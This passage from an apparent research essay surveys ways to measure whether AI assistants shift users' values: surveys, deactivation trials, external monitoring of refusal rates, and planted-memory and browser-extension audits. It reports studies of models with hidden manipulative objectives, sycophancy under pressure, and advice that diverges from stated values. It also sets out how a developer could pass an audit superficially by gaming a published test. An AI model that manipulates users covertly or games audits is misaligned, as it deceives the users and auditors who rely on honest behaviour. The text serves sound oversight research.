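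Small effects can also disappear in national averages. If a third of a country's people used AI daily and this raised their score by 0.1, the national average would rise by only 0.03. With 1,200 people in each wave and a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would typically move the difference between two waves by about 0.04. Comparing users with non-users avoids this dilution, but it misses any influence that spreads from users to everyone else.

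### Designs that could do better

A panel survey follows the same people over time, so if it started early enough, it can show whether their values differed before they adopted AI. The Dutch LISS panel, which began in 2007, is promising because it has asked the same households about personality and values for years. But even a panel can't identify the cause of a change without a comparison group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards AI weakened. Using AI may have made them more indifferent to it, or the novelty may have been wearing off for everyone.

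When a company releases a product in some places before others, the places still waiting provide a comparison group. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at American colleges that got Facebook early with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. An AI company could do the same with a feature such as memory, preferably choosing the order at random. If it starts with the places where it expects most demand, the early and late groups may already be changing at different rates.

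Researchers can study a ban much as they would a launch, by comparing people whose access changed with people whose access didn't. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over concerns about data privacy, and OpenAI cut off access there until late April. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the activity of Italian software developers with that of developers in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. But many Italians seem to have got around the ban by using VPNs, which can disguise a user's location. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on the first working day than they would otherwise have been. Developers' output fell only briefly, which *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes to such workarounds. Even if the ban had been fully effective, a month would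 be a short time for values to change, especially so soon after ChatGPT's release.

Outages are shorter still, but there are many of them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers since January 2025. On days with an eight-hour disruption, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, while programs already running kept trading. Researchers can therefore use outages to learn what people depend on AI for. A few hours offline won't undo value drift, but researchers who gave a panel short daily questionnaires could use outages to measure the temporary shifts that follow a conversation.

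### Paying people to stop

The strongest of these designs randomly assigns who has access. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 people to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

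Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also interacted with more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. People who had taken the longer break reported that they were still using AI less, so the later difference may not be a lasting effect of the break alone.

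Dropout weakens the result somewhat. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the main trial, perhaps partly because the bonus for complying was $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar estimates. Of the two-week participants who completed the survey, 81 per cent had fully complied.

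Zhao and colleagues didn't measure values, and adding a values questionnaire wouldn't be enough to detect drift. If two years of AI use had made people more ambitious, both groups would probably still be more ambitious after one went a fortnight without it, and the trial would find no difference between them. Taking AI away reveals effects that depend on continued use, so detecting drift would take a much longer break or random assignment to different kinds of assistant, as in the year-long trial outlined earlier.

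The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a project scheduled for January to December 2026, takes the second approach. Its researchers planned a randomised trial lasting several months to test how different types of AI use affect people's perceptions and expectations of others. These outcomes are closer to values than loneliness is, because someone who comes to see other people as slow or unhelpful compared with an assistant might also care less about helping them.

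### When AI answers the survey

All of these designs assume that a person wrote the answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of online workers had used a language model for a paid summarising task, though the sample was small and summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of online participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The study also found that AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than human ones.

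Standard checks may not catch a fully automated survey respondent. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built one that passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks he gave it. This shows that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is.

AI-written survey answers could look like value drift. If an assistant answers for 10 per cent of participants and scores one point higher on personal focus than they would have, the average rises by 0.1 even though nobody's values have changed. If its answers also cluster around the average, the spread of scores shrinks and people appear to be growing more alike. Both effects would increase as more people used AI to fill in surveys.

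The error would also be larger among heavy users, who are probably the most likely to let an assistant answer for them. Researchers comparing them with non-users would then mistake the assistant's values for the heavy users' own. Randomising access doesn't automatically solve this, because people who still have an assistant can use it for the survey while those without one can't. People are less tempted to hand over rating scales than written answers, since clicking a number takes a second.

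Face-to-face interviews offer better protection, and the World Values Survey has mostly relied on them. But people tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than to a screen. If a survey switched methods just as AI spread, researchers could mistake the resulting difference in answers for a change in values. They could estimate both errors by interviewing a random subset of an online panel in person.

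### Measures compared

The table includes two measures from earlier sections, the variety of topics in WildChat and the values questionnaire before and after a chat.

| Measure | What it observes | Period | Comparison group | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment ratings (Sharma and colleagues) | Signs that users are handing over their judgement | Single conversations, with a one-year trend | None | Counts potential rather than harm, and the people giving feedback may change |
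| Values expressed in chats (Huang and colleagues) | Claude's values and users' explicit statements | Single conversations from a few weeks | None | Mistakes the needs of a task for the user's own values |
| Variety of topics in WildChat | What people ask about | About a year | Conversations before a model update | New abilities change what people ask for |
| Values questionnaire around a chat (*Deflecting the Value Compass*) | Importance people give to their values | About half an hour | People who read a fixed AI text | Too short to detect lasting change |
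| Repeated national surveys | Average values in a country | Years to decades | Earlier waves and other countries | Other events change values too |
| Panels begun before AI use | The same people's values | Years | Similar people who use AI less | People choose how much to use AI |
| Staggered launches | Differences between early and late access | Months to years | Places still waiting | Early places may already be changing faster |
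| Bans and outages | What changes when access stops | Hours to weeks | Unaffected places or days | Workarounds, and too little time for values to change |
| Randomised breaks from AI (Zhao and colleagues) | Effects that depend on continued use | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later | People who stopped for one day | Lasting drift would survive the break |

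## The case for making these loops auditable, and the objections

Nobody has yet shown that an AI assistant causes lasting changes in its users' values, and most of the available measures could miss such changes if they occurred. The case for letting outsiders inspect the feedback loop now, before anyone has found harm, rests on five premises:

1. A few AI systems influence very many people, in correlated ways.
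2. Those people mostly can't detect the influence.
3. Developers may gain from influence that users would reject.
4. Feedback loops can harden, so discovering a problem late costs more.
5. The evidence disappears unless someone records it at the time.

If all five premises hold, someone independent of the developer should be able to observe the loop while it runs. Users can't correct for an influence they don't detect, and a developer that gains from the influence shouldn't be the only one checking for it. Waiting is risky if the loop becomes harder to change or the evidence disappears. But the premises aren't equally well supported.

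### Many people, a few systems

There is strong evidence that AI assistants reach many people. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, and people consult assistants about public questions as well as private ones. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. In a March 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally.

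The evidence for correlation is moderate. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's values in the same direction in the American experiment, though only briefly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare shared AI advice to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Society can then end up worse off even though each decision becomes more accurate. For example, if every employer used the same hiring program, one flaw could lead them all to reject a good candidate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that personalised systems, varied questions and distrust of AI could weaken the effect.

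An obvious objection is that books, schools and broadcasters have always shaped people's values without audits of this kind. But anyone can read a textbook or record a broadcast, and many countries inspect schools and license broadcasters, whereas an assistant gives its answers in private. Bailey, in *AI Trustwashing Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that debate is moving from public venues into personalised chats, which makes it harder for people to correct one another's errors. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that print changed public opinion over generations and left a partial historical record, whereas language models may change it within months or years. The owner of a recommender system also has information that a publisher or radio station never had, because, according to *Human-AI Coevolution*, these systems leave a trace of both the suggestion and the user's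 response.

This reply is incomplete, because priests and therapists also influence people in private and nobody audits those conversations. One priest reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT, but a church can train thousands of priests in the same doctrine. Societies accept this private influence partly because the doctrine is public. The comparison is therefore a better argument for publishing what an assistant tends to tell people than for examining its users.

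### Influence that people don't notice

Most people in the experiments described earlier didn't notice subtle influence, and general warnings didn't protect them. More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the wording and named the objective it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the hidden objective than those of people without the labels.

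So people have some ability to resist once someone shows them what is happening. They can also spot crude attempts to influence them without help. Testers of an early version recognised what the model was doing so often that Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment.

However, the labels depend on somebody knowing what to look for. Smith and colleagues knew the model's objective because they had set it, but someone would have to discover a commercial assistant's slant before its replies could be labelled. A label on one reply would also miss a slant that shows up only across many answers, like the one in the nurse's case. Because every participant talked to a manipulative model, the experiment can't show whether such labels would also make people distrust honest advice.

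Some feedback loops cause obvious harm. In an example from *Human-AI Coevolution*, navigation apps in 2017 sent so many drivers through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. A gradual change in what people care about has no such clear sign. The evidence for this premise is good for single sessions but thin for months of use, which matter more for value drift.

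### What developers gain, and how they might pass an audit

There is moderate evidence that developers could gain from influence users would reject. People tend to prefer sycophantic assistants, and OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in a user trial before the company withdrew it for flattering people. The withdrawal also shows that concern for its reputation can discourage a company from using such influence. There is much less evidence that developers deliberately seek this gain. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied models with hidden incentives, such as making users more dependent on AI, but the researchers wrote those incentives themselves.

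A developer might also learn to pass the audit without changing much else. Suppose an auditor publishes a test of whether career advice mentions family as often as pay. The developer could train the assistant to end every answer with a sentence about family, and it would pass even if its recommendations stayed the same.

This kind of adjustment is easy to automate. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) built a program that identifies the values in a model's answer, compares them with a target profile and rewrites the answer to fit. They wanted models to act on their stated values, and the program worked on the researchers' own measures. A developer could use an auditor's published classifier to adjust answers in the same way.

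Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly, as exam boards do. They can also check whether systems that score better have a smaller effect on volunteers. But the public can't judge whether secret questions are slanted, and a developer may recognise them in its own records once the auditor has asked them.

Even when an assistant passes an audit without cheating, the result can lead people to trust it too much, because the test may have measured the wrong thing. Rakshit and colleagues asked four models which of ten values they would encourage when advising someone in a dilemma, then had them give the advice. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 for how well their advice matched their stated values, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels scored about 0.3. When asked to reason step by step first, three of the four scored lower. Some of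 the mismatch may come from the classifier, which agreed with human raters well but not perfectly. Still, an auditor who only asked a model about its values, or only read its reasoning, would learn little about its advice.

The best safeguard is for auditors to report which version they tested, in what situations, and how large an effect they could have missed. "No shift above 0.4 points in 200 people over half an hour" is harder to misread than "safe". But a company may leave the limits out of its advertising, and few customers will look up the full report.

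### Whether delay makes things worse

The evidence that feedback loops strengthen over time is weak. It consists mostly of mathematical models and simulations, and the result of the lock-in model depends on levels of trust that nobody has measured. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that people are more likely to trust an assistant that fits their values, and that this trust gives it more influence over those values, which could also strengthen a loop. This mechanism is plausible but untested.

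In one simulation described in *Human-AI Coevolution*, a program sends police officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find more crime in those districts because they are there to see it, and their reports lead the program to send them back, so the loop entrenches itself. Eventually the simulated crime figures no longer resemble the historical ones. The researchers proposed a correction that makes the program less likely to send officers back as their reports come in. Late repair isn't always hard, since a developer can change a formula quickly, but there is no equivalent for people who have come to hold a view over several years.

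Some researchers think the concern about AI's influence is exaggerated. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI mostly to reinforce existing habits. They expect most people to keep following little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce at scale. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that the large effects people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. A shorter version of their argument, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, also argues that the right audience is hard to reach and that messages AI tailors to individual voters have limited effect.

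These arguments are strong for election campaigns but apply less well to assistants. A campaign has to find people and hold their attention, while someone who asks an assistant about a job or a marriage is already interested in the answer. The critics have a stronger case that it is hard to change people for long. The experiments on values found only a temporary shift, and "delve" went out of fashion within about two years.

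Small effects might still matter if enough people experience them. Boissin, who studied the conspiracy-theory dialogues, makes this point in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. If conversations with an assistant led one user in 200 to make a different decision about moving away from a parent, that would be five million people among a billion users. But if half of them moved away and half stayed because of the advice, the population would look the same. The argument from scale therefore works best when the assistant influences people in the same direction, and when the decisions are hard to reverse.

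The lack of evidence for lasting effects also partly reflects a lack of long studies. Wardle (2026) observes that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude. This limits both the critics' case and the defenders'.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to measure and limit how their systems change people's preferences. They propose that requirements grow with a system's influence, so a system with little or brief influence would need less scrutiny. This is a sensible answer to the critics, though it requires some basic measurement of every widely used assistant to find out which ones have much influence.

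### Evidence that disappears

The evidence for the last premise is strong, at least for an assistant's answers. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers can't find out what a model would have told people last year. Their project, AI Watchman, puts the same questions to models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to decline more questions about abortion, and a week later its refusals were back to normal. The timing doesn't prove that the debate caused the change, but without a weekly record the change would probably have gone unnoticed.

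Answers are only part of the loop. According to *Human-AI Coevolution*, existing studies typically have data on people's choices but not on what the system had shown them or how often the developer retrained it. Only the developer can document the retraining.

Evidence of how people behave without AI's influence may also be disappearing already. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that researchers can still find people whose behaviour AI hasn't influenced. Surveys from before 2022 cover only the questions asked at the time, but they may be the last large record of people's values without AI.

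### Auditing the system or monitoring the citizen

Privacy is a much stronger objection to measuring people than to testing systems. An auditor who puts 500 questions to an assistant every week learns about the assistant, but one who gives the assistant's users a values questionnaire learns what they think about religion, family and authority, and could leak their answers or hand them to a government.

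Governments could also use such data to steer people. If researchers found which answers made young men more respectful of authority, a government could tell companies to give more of those answers. Better measurements would be more useful for this.

Nyhan and colleagues think AI's greatest political effects may come from making monitoring easier and from state control of its development, which could build a government's preferred narratives into the technology. These risks are a good reason not to collect data on citizens' values, but they are also a reason to test models for pro-government slant, which requires no record of any citizen's beliefs. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of questions on topics politically sensitive in China. Other researchers found that answers tended to favour the government more in the languages of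 countries with less press freedom.

A government could abuse audits of systems too. It might appoint the auditor, choose the questions and call any departure from its own values "drift". Having several independent auditors publish their questions would make this harder, but it would also make it easier for developers to train on those questions. One compromise is to publish each set of questions only after replacing it, although a slanted audit may already have had its effect by then.

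Some questions can't be answered without data on people. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o, then compared how much their beliefs changed with scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging ethics in text. Almost none of the scores were related to the change in belief. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14.

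The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's new belief from the conversation. The best model had a typical error of 20 points on a 100-point scale. Predicting the same average shift for everyone would have given an error of about 22, so reading the conversation helped only a little. An auditor who has only text can find out which way an assistant leans and whether that lean has changed, but has to ask users whether they changed, whether the change lasted and whether they approve of it.

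A study could detect a small average effect without monitoring everyone. A few thousand volunteers could be enough, and researchers could publish only group results. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the study's questions may affect them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so the study would need a control group.

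### Choosing a baseline

Another objection to measuring people is that any baseline favours the existing culture. Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from a baseline. They concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. A strict limit could, for example, forbid an assistant from helping a gambler quit.

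An audit can use a baseline other than life without AI. For an educational assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. To find a defensible way to tell beneficial from harmful influence, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compare the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a sample of citizens study briefing material, discuss an issue with one another and then give their opinions again. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues report that Hewitt and colleagues found that language models generally moved people's political opinions in the same direction as the polls.

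This gives an auditor a standard other than the status quo, but someone still has to write the briefing material and decide which arguments to include. Deliberative polls also don't cover personal decisions, such as whether a particular woman should live near her mother. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting the same result against two or three baselines and letting readers judge which is fairest. Choosing those baselines still requires judging which alternatives are reasonable.

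### Records worth keeping even if drift is small

The evidence for hardening and lasting drift is weak, but it justifies keeping records that contain little personal information and that nobody could recreate later. It doesn't justify measuring every user's values or giving a regulator the power to correct those values.

| Record | What it could help to establish later | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
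| Answers to the same questions for every version of an assistant | Whether its advice changed, and when | None |
| Dated versions of the model and its standing instructions | Whether a company's decision explains the change | None |
| How much user ratings and conversations counted in each round of training | Whether people's reactions could have influenced the next version | Group totals |
| Results of trials before launch, including testers' doubts | What the company knew at the time | Group totals |
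| A values questionnaire for volunteers before and after major updates | Whether people changed | Yes, with consent |

The questionnaire would be more informative if a small random group of those volunteers kept the old version for a few months after each update. *Human-AI Coevolution* also describes a precedent from social media research. Twitter showed some users posts in reverse chronological order and others a personalised timeline. The comparison showed that personalisation amplified political messages, and that mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones. Researchers couldn't have made that comparison afterwards if Twitter had given everyone the same timeline.

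The first four records would be useful even if value drift proved negligible. They could show that an update had made an assistant more sycophantic, or that it had stopped answering questions on a subject a government disliked. Developers also have a reason to keep them. If people accuse a company in 2035 of making a generation more selfish, it will need records from the 2020s to show that its assistant didn't.

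## Testing AI systems from outside, repeatedly

Anyone can ask an assistant the same questions every week and record the answers without the developer's permission. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) classifies auditors by what they can access. A company's own teams can inspect its training data and code. Outside researchers and civil society groups usually have only "black-box" access, meaning they can choose the inputs and observe the outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues also want audits to continue after release and to estimate how likely a system is to break a stated rule, because a pass or fail doesn't show how uncertain the result is.

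### Why one test isn't enough

Metaxa and Engler base their case for continuous monitoring on four features of assistants:

- Assistants are dynamic. A model chooses its words partly at random, and developers sometimes change models or their standing instructions without saying so.
- Their answers are ephemeral. Google's AI summaries, for example, disappear when the user closes the page.
- They are embedded in other software, such as filters that block a question before the model receives it, so one model can behave differently in two products.
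- They are personalised. Stored memories and past chats change the answers from one user to the next.

Auditors can deal with answers that change or disappear by repeating a test and saving the results. They need other methods to find out how the surrounding software or a user's history affects the answers.

### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, the monitoring project that Metaxa and Engler cite. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched these topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. The system sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Wikipedia's tone is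 neutral enough that a refusal probably has to do with the subject.

Software scores the replies by looking for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat". If a GPT model rejects a text as too long, the system tries again with the first 19,000 characters and counts a second refusal. Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly, but in the 2025 paper the system queried only OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week. It queried the chat models every two weeks because each round took about ten days.

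Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent in early September, during the Texas debate, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent shortly afterwards.

These percentages come from only about ten pages per topic. GPT-5's rise on abortion consisted of two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The Israel result is also less reliable because GPT-4.1's round of 18 August covered only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 requests, and length was a stated reason for about 70 per cent of that model's refusals. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the rates changed. OpenAI had announced no new policy on abortion, and randomness or an unrelated update could also produce such a pattern.

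### Telling a real change from chance

An auditor can use GPT-5's totals to check whether a change between rounds could be due to chance. The model refused 29 of 3,774 requests on 15 August and 44 on 2 September. If the two rounds had used different pages, the difference between them would typically vary by about √(29 + 44) = 8.5 through chance. The rise of 15 is 1.8 times that, and a gap at least this large would appear about 8 per cent of the time even if GPT-5 hadn't changed.

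But both rounds used the same pages, which allows a better test. The auditor can count only the pages that switched between answer and refusal. If the model hasn't changed, a page is as likely to switch in one direction as the other. Suppose GPT-5 started refusing 20 pages and stopped refusing 5. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4 per cent of the time. If it started refusing 40 and stopped refusing 25, each round's total refusals would be the same as before, but the probability would be about 8 per cent. Both calculations assume that pages switch independently, which is doubtful for pages on the same subject.

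The auditor also has to allow for the number of comparisons. AI Watchman groups its topics into 52 categories. A test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms would flag two or three of them in every round, even for a model that never changed. A sudden rise in one category is therefore a reason to run more tests. Dai and colleagues did this by sending GPT-4.1 the same four pages 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Result before the reruns | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
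|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The page on anti-abortion movements shows how misleading a single answer can be. With a 75 per cent chance of refusal in each round, the model would refuse in one of two successive rounds but not the other 37.5 per cent of the time, even if it had not changed.

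The page "Abortion" is better evidence of a real change. If its chance of refusal had been 88 per cent all along, there would have been about a 1.4 per cent chance of no refusal in either of GPT-4.1's earlier complete rounds. This supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals on abortion probably increased. But they chose the page because its result had just changed, so the 1.4 per cent figure understates the chance of a fluke. A hundred reruns in August would have given them a proper comparison.

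Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times, and asking 20 times would raise that cost to about $220,000 to $290,000. An auditor could save money by repeating only the pages that switched and a random sample of the rest.

Counting refusals also misses less obvious changes to a text. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one calling the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or left out parts of the text. The system doesn't count these replies as refusals, so its refusal figures could fall even if a model withholds just as much.

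Repeating an encyclopedia is also very different from giving advice. To monitor the kind of emphasis that might have influenced the nurse in the earlier example, an auditor could ask 50 career questions 20 times each and record how often the answers mention family. The auditor should choose the measure in advance. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, while its developer argued that it was fair under a different definition.

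### Simulated users in longer conversations

AI Watchman sends single requests, but an assistant may hold its position at first and abandon it later. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models against a simulated user who kept up the pressure. They recorded how many turns each model took to abandon its position and how often it changed position. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, while training meant to align models with human preferences made them give in more.

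Simulated users can also have more detailed profiles. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), language models operate test accounts as users with an assigned age, city, education and political type. This lets an auditor compare how a system treats different users without relying on real volunteers.

The method shows what an assistant does under pressure, and it can be repeated cheaply with every new version. But a simulated user has no values of its own to lose, so if the model playing a lonely teenager starts agreeing with the assistant, that doesn't show that a real teenager would. Real people may also get bored, change the subject or ask a friend, and a script that leaves out those possibilities will exaggerate how far a conversation can go.

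### Planting a memory

An auditor can study personalisation by giving otherwise identical accounts different histories. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, did this with new ChatGPT accounts. They gave one account views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, and a second account views typical of Democrats. They then asked eight questions in fresh chats on both accounts and on a third with no history.

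Planting the memories was harder than the researchers expected. ChatGPT stored nothing after they repeated the statements ten times, so they had to discuss the subjects with it. On the Republican account, it argued against their objections to diversity programmes for 20 messages without storing those objections, so they finally told it directly to remember them.

Once stored, the views seemed to affect the answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for three ways to improve America, its suggestions included supporting local businesses and teaching national history for the Republican account, and affordable college and diversity initiatives for the Democratic one. Its choice of news stories showed no such pattern. The researchers asked most questions only once per account, which weakens the study. When they repeated the news question on another day, most of the stories changed for the same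 account, so some of the other differences may also be random.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, solved that problem by replacing the real product with open-source software that let him control everything around the models. He asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Each question had its own set of ten search results, which stayed the same in every run. In some runs, the software added one sentence of memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Each of these runs had a matching run without the memory. Hagar repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs in all.

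A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. The Republican memory moved those sources to the right, as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer would. The Democratic memory had no clear effect compared with no memory. A placebo sentence about a houseplant made no detectable difference either.

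When the memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy claim in 54 per cent of answers, up from 24 per cent. The three OpenAI models never cited one. This result is relevant to lock-in because a citation puts the article in front of a reader who is already suspicious, even though it isn't an endorsement.

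To check whether the difference could be due to chance, Hagar randomly swapped the "memory" and "no memory" labels within matched pairs 100,000 times and counted how often this produced a difference as large as the real one. This makes the results much firmer than those from the ChatGPT accounts. However, they may not carry over to commercial apps, which have their own software and build up memories over many conversations. An auditor could use the controlled version to find an effect and real accounts to check whether it occurs in the product.

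### Donated logs and borrowed accounts

Planted histories are invented, so they can't show what assistants remember about actual people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined records that ChatGPT users had requested from OpenAI under European data protection law and then donated. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports the results for 2,050 memories from 80 people. Users had explicitly asked for only 4 per cent of the memories, and the system had created the rest itself. Of all the memories, 28 per cent contained information that European law treats as sensitive.

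Donated logs are the best outside evidence of what people ask AI systems and what they are told. They also record past conversations, which a new test can't recover. But people who donate their logs may differ from those who don't, and they may delete the most revealing chats before donating. Like the transcripts Anthropic studied, logs alone can't show whether anyone's values changed.

Researchers can also ask people to run a short test on their own accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants pasted 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts and shared their stored memories and custom instructions. This method tests the same questions on accounts with real histories, but one session can't separate the effect of that history from other differences between users. An auditor could ask participants to repeat the questions with memory switched off.

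### Changing what volunteers see

The methods described so far don't change what people see, so they can't measure how it affects them. A browser extension can change a page after the company has sent it, which lets researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions and measure the effects without the company's help.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension on X. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, it moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted the volunteers' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *Outer Limits* (2026) goes further and replaces content within Reddit pages. Volunteers' votes and comments on the replacement content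 stay within their browser and the study's server, so other Reddit users never see them.

The same approach is practical on an assistant. Participants in *GPTFootprint* (2025) used ChatGPT for seven days with an extension that showed them ChatGPT's environmental impact and logged data. An extension could also alter the answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggested. For example, it could have a second model rewrite career advice to mention family more often. For a fair comparison, the extension should also reword the control group's answers without changing their emphasis.

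The extension changes only what appears on the screen, so the assistant's record still contains the original answer and its next reply may refer to something the user never saw. Extensions also don't cover conversations in phone apps. People may act on the altered advice, so small changes of emphasis are easier to justify than false information.

### Bots that separate choice from recommendation

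Researchers spent years arguing about whether YouTube leads people to extreme videos or people look for them. Viewing histories can't settle this, because each click reflects both the viewer's taste and what YouTube offered. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate the two.

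The bots are programs that watch videos. Several of them first watch the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube builds the same profile of each. One then continues with what the user actually watched, while the counterfactual bots follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation. If the bot that copies the user ends up with more partisan videos than the others, the user's own choices account for the difference.

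On average, relying on the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than users' own choices did, especially for users who watched the most partisan material. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adjusted within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations took longer.

The result is good evidence about what YouTube recommended, but a bot has no tastes for the recommendations to change. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, the method would count their later clicks as their own choice. It therefore can't detect influence on people's values, which matters most here.

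The method is harder to adapt to an assistant. An auditor could replay the first 20 messages of a donated conversation, then have one bot continue with the user's real messages while another asks neutral questions. But the user wrote those messages in reply to particular answers, and the assistant will answer differently this time, so the old messages will soon stop making sense.

### The 2020 Meta experiments

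The largest attempt to measure how a feed changes people was a series of experiments that outside academics ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on consenting users around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

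In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues challenged the interpretation of this result in a letter to *Science* titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The experiment overlapped with emergency changes Meta had made to its algorithm around the election to reduce the spread of misinformation. The letter's data showed a marked fall in views of untrustworthy news during that period. The control group's "usual algorithm" was therefore stricter than normal, and might have compared less well with the chronological feed in an ordinary month.

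Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those three months, since both groups lived through the same election. The criticism does limit how far the result applies to other times. It probably matters more for the findings about untrustworthy sources than for those about attitudes, although a longer period with the ordinary algorithm might have affected attitudes too.

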